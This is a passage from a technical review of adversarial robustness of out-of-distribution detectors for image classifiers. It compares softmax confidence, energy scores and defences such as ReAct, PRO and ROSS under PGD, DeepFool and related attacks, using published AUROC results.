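The gradient of this expression is Jᵀ(p − u), where every entry of u is 1/K. In the example above, p − u is (0.16, 0.16, −0.31), so a step against the gradient lowers the logits of both leading classes and raises the third. At complete certainty, p − u is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), so the gradient doesn't vanish there either.

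If the average logit is nearly constant, as weight decay encourages, this is almost the same as attacking the energy score, so one set of perturbed images should work against both detectors. Measuring softmax confidence on the CIFAR-100 images that reduced detection by the energy score to 2.1% would be a simple test. Until someone does this, 18.5% is best read as an upper limit on the detection performance that softmax confidence retains under attack.

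### Earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues had already shown this collapse in 2020, when they attacked the softmax confidence of a DenseNet using ten steps and a budget of only 1/255. They altered both the ID and OOD images and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. The AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.9% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100. With a budget of 2/255, it fell to 1.2% on CIFAR-10. These figures are lower than those in the 2026 experiments despite the smaller budgets, probably in large part because the attack lowered confidence on ID images while raising it on OOD images. The networks and some of the OOD datasets also differed.

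A classifier of German traffic signs held up better at first. Its AUROC fell from 98.5% to 73.3% at 1/255 and to 26.1% at 2/255. Judged by AUROC alone, the detector still seemed to work at 1/255, but its FPR95 had already risen from 1.1% to 97.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a large set of unaltered outlier images to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. This training raised AUROC without an attack to 98.5%, well above the ordinary classifier's, but gave little protection against an attack of size 1/255, which reduced AUROC to 25.1%.

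In 2022, Fort tested whether larger networks with more training data do better, using a large vision transformer pretrained on a big image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The OOD images were 128 photographs from CIFAR-10, a hard near-OOD test. A score-raising attack at 1/255 reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence from 94.28% to 27.48%.

Fort's attack took 30 small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and did not project the image back into a budget. The result at 1/255 came from interpolating each image's score between steps. PGD with the full budget might have reduced detection further, so the figure may overstate the transformer's robustness. The sample was also small, but a drop of 67 points is far too large to be due to chance.

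In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued that weak tests had made several research groups' defences look better than they were. Some tests attacked the predicted class instead of the detector, some used budgets as small as 1/255, and others left the ID images unperturbed. They instead ran PGD end to end, from the pixels to the detection score, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives their AUROCs for softmax confidence, in percent, averaged over eight OOD datasets with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

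| Classifier | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |

OSAD adds denoising layers and extra training tasks to adversarial training. ALOE, Chen and colleagues' method, trains on attacked versions of both ID images and outliers. Its AUROC was 91.3% in its original test, with both groups attacked at 1/255, but 28.7% here, where it was trained and tested at 8/255.

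When the attack altered both groups, every earlier defence scored below 50%, whichever score it used. The best reached 41.5% on CIFAR-10. These results are worse than random, but the two-sided test is demanding. Against one-sided attacks, ALOE stayed above 50%. The defended networks also did much better than the undefended transformer when both groups were attacked, though they were worse at detection on clean images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used only ten attack steps against these earlier methods, so a longer attack might have lowered the figures further.

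### Attackers without access to the network

In all the results so far, the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker without them could compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers, or query the detector repeatedly and keep the changes that help.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried both approaches on their attack-resistant network, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. For the transfer test, they used perturbations computed on ATD, a robust detector built by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. For the query test, they adapted Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, and ran it for 1,000 iterations per attack. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence in percent.

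| OOD data and attack | No attack | Exact gradients | Transfer | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, score-raising | 85.7 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100, score-lowering | 85.7 | 66.0 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
| SVHN, score-raising | 95.0 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| SVHN, score-lowering | 95.0 | 78.6 | 90.6 | 88.9 |

Square Attack did about 40% as much damage as the attack with exact gradients, and the transferred perturbations did between 25% and 40% as much. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps but doesn't make the detector safe.

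The same search would probably do more harm to an ordinary classifier than these figures suggest, because its logits change more easily. A real attacker may have less information than the test allows. Square Attack needs a numerical score to check whether each change helped, but a deployed system might reveal only whether it accepted the image. However, a real attacker could also make more than 1,000 queries.

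A gradient-free attack on an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier could also help show whether the 18.5% result reflects the score or the attack, because such an attack does not depend on the gradient of softmax confidence.

### Larger images

Most of these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels. The main exception is Fort's transformer, which takes inputs of 384 × 384, so the small CIFAR photographs had to be enlarged, and the attack changed the enlarged versions. This gave the attacker 144 times as many pixel values to change, although the images contained no extra detail.

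Fort measured how much it matters whether the attacker changes images before or after they are enlarged, using a different score, the feature-based Mahalanobis distance. At 1/255, changing the enlarged images reduced its AUROC from 97.98% to 41.33%, while changing only the original small images left it at 93.11%. Fort did not repeat the comparison for softmax confidence, but part of the drop from 94.28% to 27.48% may come from letting the attacker alter the network's input directly, which gives more freedom than supplying a small image file.

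The comparison between the two scores would matter more on ImageNet, whose photographs contain real detail at higher resolution. In tests without an attack, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC over five OOD datasets of 81.5% with softmax confidence and 84.0% with energy for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Energy's 2.5-point lead is larger there than on either CIFAR dataset. Stoica and colleagues used ImageNet only for tests without an attack. The main robustness comparison in *TriScore* covers four ImageNet classifiers, but its attacks target only the classifier, not the detector.

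Results on somewhat harder datasets give little reason to expect scale alone to help. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that robust detectors did much worse with CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet as the ID data than with CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, no method they tested kept an AUROC above 50% when both the ID and OOD images were attacked. They could not attribute the decline to the number of classes alone.

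## What attacks on the label do to the scores, and the reverse

Most attacks on image classifiers are designed only to cause a wrong label, not to change detection scores, so an OOD detector might still catch the altered image. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* distinguishes "robust OOD detection", which is resistance to direct attacks on the detector, from "unified robustness", in which a single method handles both OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier.

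An altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so by the working rule used so far it is in-distribution, and a detector is right to accept it. Experiments on label attacks nevertheless treat attacked images as the group to reject and clean test images as the group to accept. An AUROC above 50% then means that the detector tends to score attacked images as less familiar than clean ones, and an AUROC below 50% means the opposite.

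### Where the attack stops

To change a label, an attacker has to make another logit overtake the largest one. The two logits are equal at the decision boundary, so softmax confidence there is at most 50%, however high it was on the original input.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and stop just past the decision boundary. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat and steps towards the nearest point on it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works on the difference between two logits and stops once the wrong class's logit leads by a chosen margin, which can be zero.

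PGD has no such stopping point. It raises the cross-entropy, which equals the energy score minus the true class's logit z_y and has no upper limit. Once a wrong class w has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to ∇z_w − ∇z_y, so further steps tend to raise z_w and lower z_y. Confidence climbs back towards 1, and the energy score keeps rising with z_w.

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for a chosen class t, which equals the energy score minus the logit z_t, so it raises z_t while holding the energy score down. The invented logits below show what a three-class classifier might output after each kind of attack on an image whose true class is listed first.

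| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12, 2, 0 | 1.000 | 12.00 |
| Just past the boundary, true logit lowered | 7, 7.1, 0 | 0.525 | 7.74 |
| Just past the boundary, wrong logit raised | 12, 12.1, 0 | 0.525 | 12.74 |
| Long untargeted attack | 4, 20, 1 | 1.000 | 20.00 |
| Targeted attack | 1, 7, 0 | 0.997 | 7.00 |

The decision boundary limits softmax confidence but not the energy score, which can end up below or above its starting value. After a targeted attack, the two scores may even disagree, with high softmax confidence and an unusually low energy score.

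### Attacked images that look more familiar than real ones

Hein and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 80 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, about three times the usual budget. An ordinary classifier's average confidence rose from 94.9% on the clean images to 100.0% on the attacked ones. The AUROC for separating clean from attacked images by confidence was 3.4%, so a detector that rejects low confidence would almost always have rejected a clean image before an attacked one. The AUROC was 0.4% on SVHN and 1.0% on CIFAR-100. It was 35.8% on MNIST, where the average confidence on clean digits was already 99.1%.

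ACET, which trains the network to be uncertain about optimised noise, helped somewhat even though its training included no attacked photographs. It lowered the average confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 63.3% and raised the AUROC to 51.2%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The energy score behaves the same way under long attacks. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attacks on an undefended WideResNet, using the CIFAR-10 test set. Untargeted PGD reduced accuracy to 0% and pushed the energy scores far above those of clean images. A targeted attack pushed them below the clean scores. The Carlini-Wagner attack and Square Attack barely changed them. Mirza and colleagues attribute the Carlini-Wagner result to the attack's loss, which contains a difference between logits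 and no term that moves the energy score.

If the energy score were the log density of natural images, PGD would produce images more probable than real photographs. Mirza and colleagues explain that such images are more likely only under the model and lie away from the real data. This is another reason to doubt that an ordinary classifier's energy score measures density.

The overshoot continues after the label has changed. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023), Beadini and Masi attacked a classifier of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, at ε = 8/255. Accuracy fell from 84% to 0% early in a 40-step attack, but the average energy score kept rising with the number of steps. Mirza and colleagues found the same dependence on step count on CIFAR-10 for networks of 20, 32 and 56 layers, with smaller changes in the deeper ones, and extended the measurement to CIFAR-100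 in their supplement.

### Rejecting scores that are too high

Beadini and Masi used the overshoot to detect adversarial images, rejecting any image whose energy score was too high. On CIFAR-10, this method caught 98.4% of images attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255 and wrongly rejected 1.6% of clean ones. Against APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, it caught 85.5%.

This rule is the opposite of the usual OOD rule, which rejects low scores. A system could combine the two and accept only scores within an interval, but an attacker can then aim for the interval. Beadini and Masi demonstrated this with an attack that maximises the cross-entropy minus λ times the energy score. Substituting the definition of cross-entropy gives

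objective = −z_y + (1 − λ) × energy score

With λ = 1, the energy score drops out of the loss, so the attack only lowers the true class's logit. Zhu and colleagues had already found that lowering this logit alone fools a classifier as well as the full attack. Beadini and Masi used λ = 1.2, which also slightly penalises a high energy score. Accuracy still fell to 0%, a little more gradually than before, while the energy scores of clean and attacked images largely overlapped. An attack can therefore change the label without producing an abnormal energy score, and the overshoot is a side effect of the loss that PGD usually maximises.

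### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest comparison, testing 16 post-hoc detectors against attacks on the classifier. PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Another attack applied PGD to a small random patch with no limit on the size of the change, so the result was visible. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

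| Attack | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, energy | ImageNet, softmax | ImageNet, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6 | 39.6 | 27.0 | 24.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Patch PGD | 74.7 | 73.8 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| FGSM | 81.1 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepFool | 86.9 | 84.7 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 63.8 |

The results for PGD and DeepFool fit the account of where attacks stop. Images attacked with PGD looked more familiar than clean ones on all three datasets, while images attacked with DeepFool looked less familiar. DeepFool was easiest to detect on CIFAR-10, where the classifier gets 95% of clean images right and its confidence is probably seldom as low as it is at a decision boundary. Accuracy is only about 77% on CIFAR-100 and 76% on ImageNet, so a confidence near one half is less unusual there.

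Even on CIFAR-10, at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, softmax confidence accepted 39.8% of DeepFool images and energy accepted 51.2%. This difference would make sense if closeness to the decision boundary limits softmax confidence but not energy. Both detectors accepted more than 99% of PGD images, although their AUROCs were about 40%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. The PGD images rarely had scores low enough for a detector to reject them.

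FGSM uses as much of the perturbation budget as PGD, yet both scores detected its examples fairly well, so using the whole budget does not by itself produce high scores. The likely reason is that FGSM takes only one step. It follows the gradient at the original image, but in trained ReLU networks the gradient changes a great deal along the way. One large step can lower the true class's logit without raising a rival's very much, whereas PGD corrects its direction as it goes and keeps raising the rival's logit. FGSM also changed the label less often, with a success rate of 59% on CIFAR-10 compared with 99.9% for PGD.

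The PGD results on CIFAR-10 differ widely between papers. Beadini and Masi's detection rate implies that an ordinary energy detector would have had an AUROC of about 3% or less at 8/255, compared with the 39.6% that Lorenz and colleagues measured at the same budget. The networks differed, and perhaps the attack settings did too. Both attacks changed nearly every label, so a label attack's success rate is a poor predictor of how far it moves the score.

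Lorenz and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 detectors was adequate. Two based on the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the training classes did best against PGD. On ImageNet, one of them reached 99.95% against PGD and 90.0% against the patch attack, but only 52.9% against FGSM and 49.2% against DeepFool. Energy, by contrast, had its lowest AUROCs against PGD and the patch attack. One explanation is that a long attack pushes the features much further towards the wrong class than those of any clean image. Such features count as unfamiliar under a distance score but as strong evidence for the class under the energy score. None of these attacks targeted the distance score.

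### Results on ImageNet that do not fit

*TriScore*, which combines energy with two other signals, includes a larger test on ImageNet. It covers four networks, two of them transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), and ten attacks on the classifier. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 4/255. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary energy score in percent.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
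|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 49.4 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| RegNet | 73.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Swin-T | 62.8 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 55.2 |

Only ResNet-50 showed the expected order, with PGD harder to detect than the two attacks that stop at the boundary. On the other three networks, PGD was easier to detect than either of those attacks, and its AUROC stayed well above 50%. On ViT-B/16, softmax confidence gave almost the same figures as energy: 62.6% against FGSM, 55.7% against PGD and 51.9% against Carlini-Wagner.

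The Carlini-Wagner AUROC for softmax confidence, 52%, is the hardest to explain. If the attacked images lay just past the boundary, their confidence would be about a half or less. Nearly half of the clean photographs would then have to score lower than that, which is unlikely for a classifier that labels about 80% of them correctly.

A second measurement supports this. *TriScore* uses a version of FPR95 that gives the share of clean images rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the attacked ones. That share would be 95% if the two groups had identical scores. It was 94.2% for softmax confidence and 94.3% for energy, about what we would expect if the attack had barely changed either score.

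The perturbations may have partly disappeared before the images reached the detector. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 brightness levels. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation with a total length below about 0.76, spread evenly, changes every value by less than half a level, so saving the file would erase it. Resizing an attacked image could also weaken the perturbation. Attacks that stop at the boundary would be affected most, because even a slight weakening could move the image back across it.

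Another experiment in *TriScore* suggests that the handling of the images matters. It ran 40 steps of PGD against the classifier alone, again at 4/255, and set the combined detector to reject 5% of clean images. On Swin-T, only 16.3% of the attacked images were both misclassified and accepted, compared with 77.0% on ResNet-50. PGD normally fools an undefended classifier on almost every image, so the detector must have rejected more than 80% of the attacked Swin-T images. That would require an AUROC of nearly 80%, but the same detector scored 62.9% against PGD on Swin-T in the main comparison.

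The main comparison in *TriScore* also disagrees with Lorenz and colleagues. For energy on ResNet-50 at 4/255, they measured an AUROC of 0.1% against PGD, while *TriScore* reports 49.4%. The patch attack also shows a large gap, 10.6% compared with 52.6%, but the results for FGSM and DeepFool differ by less than three points. The cause is unknown. A simple check would be to count how many images still fool the classifier in the form the detector receives. Without that count, the ImageNet figures are weak evidence about where attacks stop, and an AUROC of 50% to 60% against a label attack may be due more to the test than to the score.

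### Changing the score and keeping the label

An attacker can also corrupt a classifier's confidence without changing any of its predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) proposed an attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of incorrect ones. The classifier ends up more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

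In an invented example, a classifier labels one image correctly, with logits of 12, 2 and 0, and another wrongly, with logits of 3, 2.5 and 0. An attacker changes the logits to 7.1, 7 and 0 for the first image and 9, 2 and 0 for the second. Neither predicted label changes, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. But confidence falls from nearly 100% to 52.5% on the first image and rises from 60.4% to 99.9% on the second. The order of the energy scores also reverses, from 12.0 and 3.5 to 7.7 and 9.0.

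Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ImageNet classifiers, including cases where the attacker had no access to the network. Very small perturbations severely damaged softmax confidence, as well as the confidence from two methods that average several predictions, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Their experiments concern errors on in-distribution images, not OOD detection. But lowering the confidence of a correctly labelled image also lowers the score an OOD detector uses, so the detector may reject the image even though its label never changed.

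Keeping the label is easier still for OOD inputs, because an attack can raise the score by strengthening the class that the network already predicts. This makes the label more stable, so a defence based on detecting unstable predictions would be less likely to flag the input.

### What a stable label guarantees

Both kinds of attack depend on how far a permitted perturbation can move the logits. Suppose no logit can change by more than c. An attack then cannot change the label if the largest logit leads the next by more than 2c, but it may still move the energy score by up to c. With c = 4 and a lead of 10, the label cannot change, but the energy score may move by as much as 4. That is almost the whole gap of 4.08 between the energy scores of the CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number that Liu and colleagues compared.

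A guarantee that the label cannot change ensures only that the leading class stays ahead. With ten classes, softmax confidence could still lie anywhere from just above 10% to nearly 100%. The guarantee doesn't limit the energy score, since adding the same number to every logit changes the score without affecting the label.

In the other direction, softmax confidence and energy differ. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the label, and an attacker applies only a fraction t of it. As t grows from 0 to 1, the logits change continuously, so at some point the leading class must tie with another. Softmax confidence there is at most 50%, and tδ is within the budget because it is smaller than δ. An attacker who can change an image's label can therefore also lower its confidence to 50% or less. If the detector's threshold is above 50%, that smaller perturbation is a successful score-lowering attack.

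Conversely, a guarantee that softmax confidence stays above 50% for every perturbation within the budget also guarantees that the label won't change. A stable energy score gives no such guarantee, because one logit can fall while another rises to its former value. Even for softmax confidence, the perturbation that finally changes the label need not lower the score, as the long PGD attacks show.

In practice, training against label attacks tends to steady the energy score. Mirza and colleagues found that the more robust a classifier's labels were, the less its energy score differed between clean and attacked images. During adversarial training on PGD images, the energy scores of clean and attacked images stayed close for most of the training, then separated sharply just as the error on attacked test images began to rise. With TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the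 softmax outputs for an image and its attacked version, the gap stayed almost constant.

Mirza and colleagues explain this by rewriting the TRADES penalty. If z* stands for the logits after the attack, the penalty is

average of (z_k − z*_k), weighted by p_k, + change in energy score

The change in energy appears in the formula, but the penalty does not limit it. If an attack adds 5 to every logit, the first term is −5 and the second is +5, so the penalty is zero. TRADES can therefore make a label stable while the energy score can still change. The attacks that Mirza and colleagues used also targeted the classifier, so their objective does not reward such a shift.

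In experiments by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier still had a softmax AUROC below 50% when the attacker targeted the score on only the ID images or only the OOD images. Even a thorough test of label robustness doesn't measure the robustness of the detection scores, so each score has to be tested separately.

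## Whether changing the score formula helps

A detector can compute other scores from a frozen classifier besides softmax confidence and energy. Researchers have proposed dozens, mostly to improve detection on ordinary data but sometimes to resist attacks. Some rescale the logits or cap the features that produce them. Others test how the score changes for inputs close to the image, or combine several signals.

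### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. If m is the predicted class, softmax confidence becomes

confidence at T = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ m of exp(−(z_m − z_j)/T))

A temperature above 1 makes the network look less certain and slightly improves out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on ordinary data. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that on CIFAR-100 it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 80.3% to 80.9% on near-OOD images and from 77.8% to 78.7% on far-OOD ones.

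Temperature scaling doesn't block score-raising attacks, because a perturbation that widens every gap z_m − z_j raises confidence at every temperature. In the earlier three-class example, an attack changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0.5 to 6, 0 and −0.5. At T = 10, confidence rises only from 0.362 to 0.483, but ordinary ID images also score lower at this temperature, so the threshold is lower too.

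At temperature T, the gradient of log confidence is Jᵀ(e_m − p)/T, where p holds the probabilities at that temperature. Temperature changes only the weights on the rows of J. A high temperature can even help an attacker who wants to lower confidence. For the logits 6, 0 and −0.5, raising T from 1 to 10 increases 1 − p_m from 0.004 to 0.517, so rounding is less likely to erase the gradient.

At very high temperatures, both scores become simple functions of the logits:

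log confidence ≈ (largest logit − average logit)/T − log K

energy score ≈ average logit + T log K

At high temperatures, if the average logit is nearly constant across images, softmax confidence ranks them almost exactly as the maximum logit does, so an attacker can raise the confidence by raising that logit. The energy score loses most of its information under the same conditions, which would explain why Liu and colleagues found that high temperatures made it worse.

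### Capping the features

ReAct, another post-hoc method, changes the features h(x) before the final layer. It replaces every feature above a cap with the cap, because unusually large features are more common in OOD images. ASH, a related method, sets the smaller features to zero and keeps the largest. Both then usually compute the energy score from the altered features.

Features that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so a cap c limits each logit:

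z_k ≤ b_k + c × (sum of the positive weights in w_k)

Capping the features limits how high an attacker can push the score. But that limit must lie above the detection threshold, because the detector has to accept 95% of ID images and their features pass through the same cap. The attacker therefore only has to raise the score to that of an ordinary ID image.

For example, suppose a logit is the sum of ten features, ReAct caps each feature at 2, and the threshold is 10. An OOD image with two features at 8 and the rest at 0 scores 16 without the cap and 4 with it, so ReAct rejects it. If an attacker raises the eight inactive features to 0.8 each, the score becomes 10.4 and the detector accepts the image. The gradient is zero for the two capped features, but the attacker can still use the gradients for the other eight. The cap also doesn't stop an attacker from lowering the features of an ID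 image.

Published attacks aimed directly at ReAct or ASH are hard to find, but *TriScore* includes both in its comparison of attacks on the label. The table gives the AUROC in percent, first for ordinary OOD images and then for attacked ID images, averaged over ten attacks.

| Network | Energy, OOD | ReAct, OOD | ASH, OOD | Energy, attacked | ReAct, attacked | ASH, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
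| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 54.6 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| RegNet | 92.1 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 51.1 |

On ResNet-50, ASH led energy by more than four points on OOD images but by only about one on attacked images. On RegNet, both methods did worse than plain energy in both tests. The table is weak evidence about robustness because the attacks did not target the scores and some of the results are hard to reconcile with other measurements. It does show that altering the features doesn't reliably help, even against attackers who ignore the detector.

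### Searching around the image

ODIN and PRO move the image before scoring it. ODIN takes one small gradient step towards higher softmax confidence and also applies temperature scaling. PRO, the method of Chen, Yeh and colleagues, searches for the lowest score nearby:

PRO score of x = lowest S(x + δ) over all δ with no pixel change above r

It approximates this minimum by taking several steps against the sign of the gradient, recording the score at each step and returning the lowest. The method relies on this search lowering OOD scores more than ID ones.

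Without an attack, PRO reduced the FPR95 of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 from 37.2% to 31.4%, while ODIN's was 63.8%. Chen, Yeh and colleagues explain that ODIN raises the confidence of near-OOD images more than that of ID images, which is already close to the maximum.

An exact search would limit score-raising attacks. If the search radius r is at least as large as the attacker's budget ε, the original image x lies within the region that PRO searches around the attacked image x + δ, so the attacked image's PRO score cannot exceed S(x), the ordinary score of the original. But score-lowering attacks would become more powerful, because the attacker could lower an ID image's score to the lowest value of S within ε + r of the image, rather than within ε.

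In practice, the search takes only a few gradient steps, so it can miss the minimum. An attacker can look for regions where the search stalls, such as where the network's confidence is so high that rounding distorts the gradient.

Stoica and colleagues measured both methods on the networks they used for the undefended scores. They applied PRO to GEN, the generalised entropy score. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

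| ID data | Score | Lowering, 4/255 | Raising, 4/255 | Lowering, 8/255 | Raising, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 48.7 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 50.4 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | GEN | 52.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PRO with GEN | 71.9 | 41.3 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 32.4 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 27.8 | 31.4 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
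| CIFAR-100 | GEN | 23.2 | 23.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PRO with GEN | 24.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

ODIN changed little on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it did better than softmax confidence against score-raising attacks and worse against score-lowering ones. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's two figures at 4/255, but its table has them as shown here.)

PRO helped considerably on CIFAR-10, mostly against score-lowering attacks, where an exact search would let the attacker lower scores further. It probably helped because it also lowers the scores of unattacked OOD images, which preserves some of the ranking. PRO hardly helped on CIFAR-100. Chen, Yeh and colleagues found that the same perturbation shifts ID images' scores more in networks with more classes, which removes the contrast that PRO depends on.

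These figures probably overstate PRO's robustness. The attacks followed the gradient of the base score, so they aimed for a high score at a single point rather than across its whole neighbourhood.

PRO may work better with an adversarially trained classifier. If the average cross-entropy on ID images stays below L under the worst permitted perturbation, their lowest softmax confidences average more than exp(−L), which is about 61% for L = 0.5. This bound limits how far attacks can lower ID scores on average, but it does not cover OOD images, which are not part of the training. The protection comes from training a different classifier, not from changing the score formula.

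### The median of 25 noisy copies

ROSS, the defence that Stoica and colleagues proposed, uses random noise instead of gradient steps. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and computes the base score of every copy. It then takes the median M of the 25 scores and their spread D, which is the median distance of the scores from M. A stable score counts as a sign of familiarity, but only if the median is already high:

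ROSS score = min(t, M) + max(0, M − t) × (1 + 0.05/D)

Here t is the median score that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. If t is 5, an image with a median of 7 and a spread of 0.1 gets a ROSS score of 8, while one with the same median but a spread of 0.5 gets 7.2. An image with a median of 4 falls below t, so its score stays at 4. Without the condition on the median, the formula would also raise OOD scores that are steady but low.

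An attacker has to get at least 13 of the 25 copies past the threshold to move the median past it, so a perturbation that works only at one exact combination of pixel values fails. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, of each base score and its ROSS version at ε = 8/255.

| ID data and score | Lowering, plain | Lowering, ROSS | Raising, plain | Raising, ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 27.9 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 52.7 |
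| CIFAR-10, energy | 20.8 | 57.0 | 3.2 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 18.5 | 38.0 | 5.7 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 2.1 | 43.8 | 5.2 | 43.9 |

These are large improvements, but the detector still does only about as well as guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. With ROSS, the softmax detector on CIFAR-10 still accepted 89.8% of the OOD images after a score-raising attack. The gain is more useful at 2/255, where ROSS reduced that share from 92.6% to 55.9%.

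Without an attack, ROSS lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 84.2%. The noise level controls the trade-off between performance with and without an attack, as Stoica and colleagues showed for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with both attacks at 8/255.

| Noise | No attack | Lowering | Raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
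| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

With noise of 0.25, the attacks reduce the detector's performance only slightly because it barely distinguishes ID from OOD images even without an attack.

### Where the protection comes from

The stability bonus contributes less than the design suggests. It applies only when the median is above t, and it can only increase the score, so a detector with its threshold at t makes the same decisions as one that uses the median alone.

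The results on ordinary data mostly agree. With GEN as the base score, the median alone and the full ROSS score had almost the same FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (69.5% for both) and ImageNet (49.0% and 48.6%). On CIFAR-10, ROSS reduced FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%, which is possible only if the threshold on the test images was above t. Stoica and colleagues give no results for the median alone under attack, so the bonus may have contributed little or nothing to the robustness they measured.

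The bonus may even help a successful attacker. If an attack brings the softmax confidence of all 25 copies to within 0.001 of 1, their spread is at most 0.001, and the formula multiplies the excess over t by more than 50.

Taking the median score over noisy copies of an input protects only if the score is nonlinear. For a linear score w · x, the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the median over many copies is almost exactly the score without noise. A perturbation δ then shifts both the median and the original score by w · δ. Smoothing can help a real network because its gradient varies between the noisy copies, so a direction that raises the score of one copy may barely change the score of another. An attacker has to find a direction that raises the score of most copies.

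Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found a related trade-off in defences that randomly transform images before classifying them. These defences protected best when the classifier handled the transformed images badly. When the researchers fine-tuned classifiers on transformed images to restore accuracy, attacks became more successful again. They concluded that such defences work by introducing errors rather than by making the classifier inherently robust. ROSS leaves its classifier frozen, so it avoids this loss of protection but has worse detection on ordinary images.

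### How strong were the attacks on ROSS?

In the main experiments, the attack followed the gradient of the base score on the image without noise and never used the noisy copies, the median or the spread. Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the base score gives a precise gradient, whereas an average over noisy copies gives an uncertain one.

The standard way to attack a randomised defence is to use that average. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied a method called expectation over transformation. For a random transformation t,

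gradient of the average of f(t(x)) = average of the gradients of f(t(x))

At each step, the attacker makes several randomly transformed copies of the image, averages their gradients and uses the average to update the image. Stoica and colleagues tried this against ROSS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, with five copies. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher and the FPR95 about seven points lower.

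If a detector-aware attack is weaker than an attack on the base score alone, that is a reason to doubt the attack rather than trust the defence. An attacker who knows the whole detector can always use the perturbation from the simpler attack, so the best detector-aware attack must be at least as strong. If it turns out weaker, the optimisation failed to find that perturbation.

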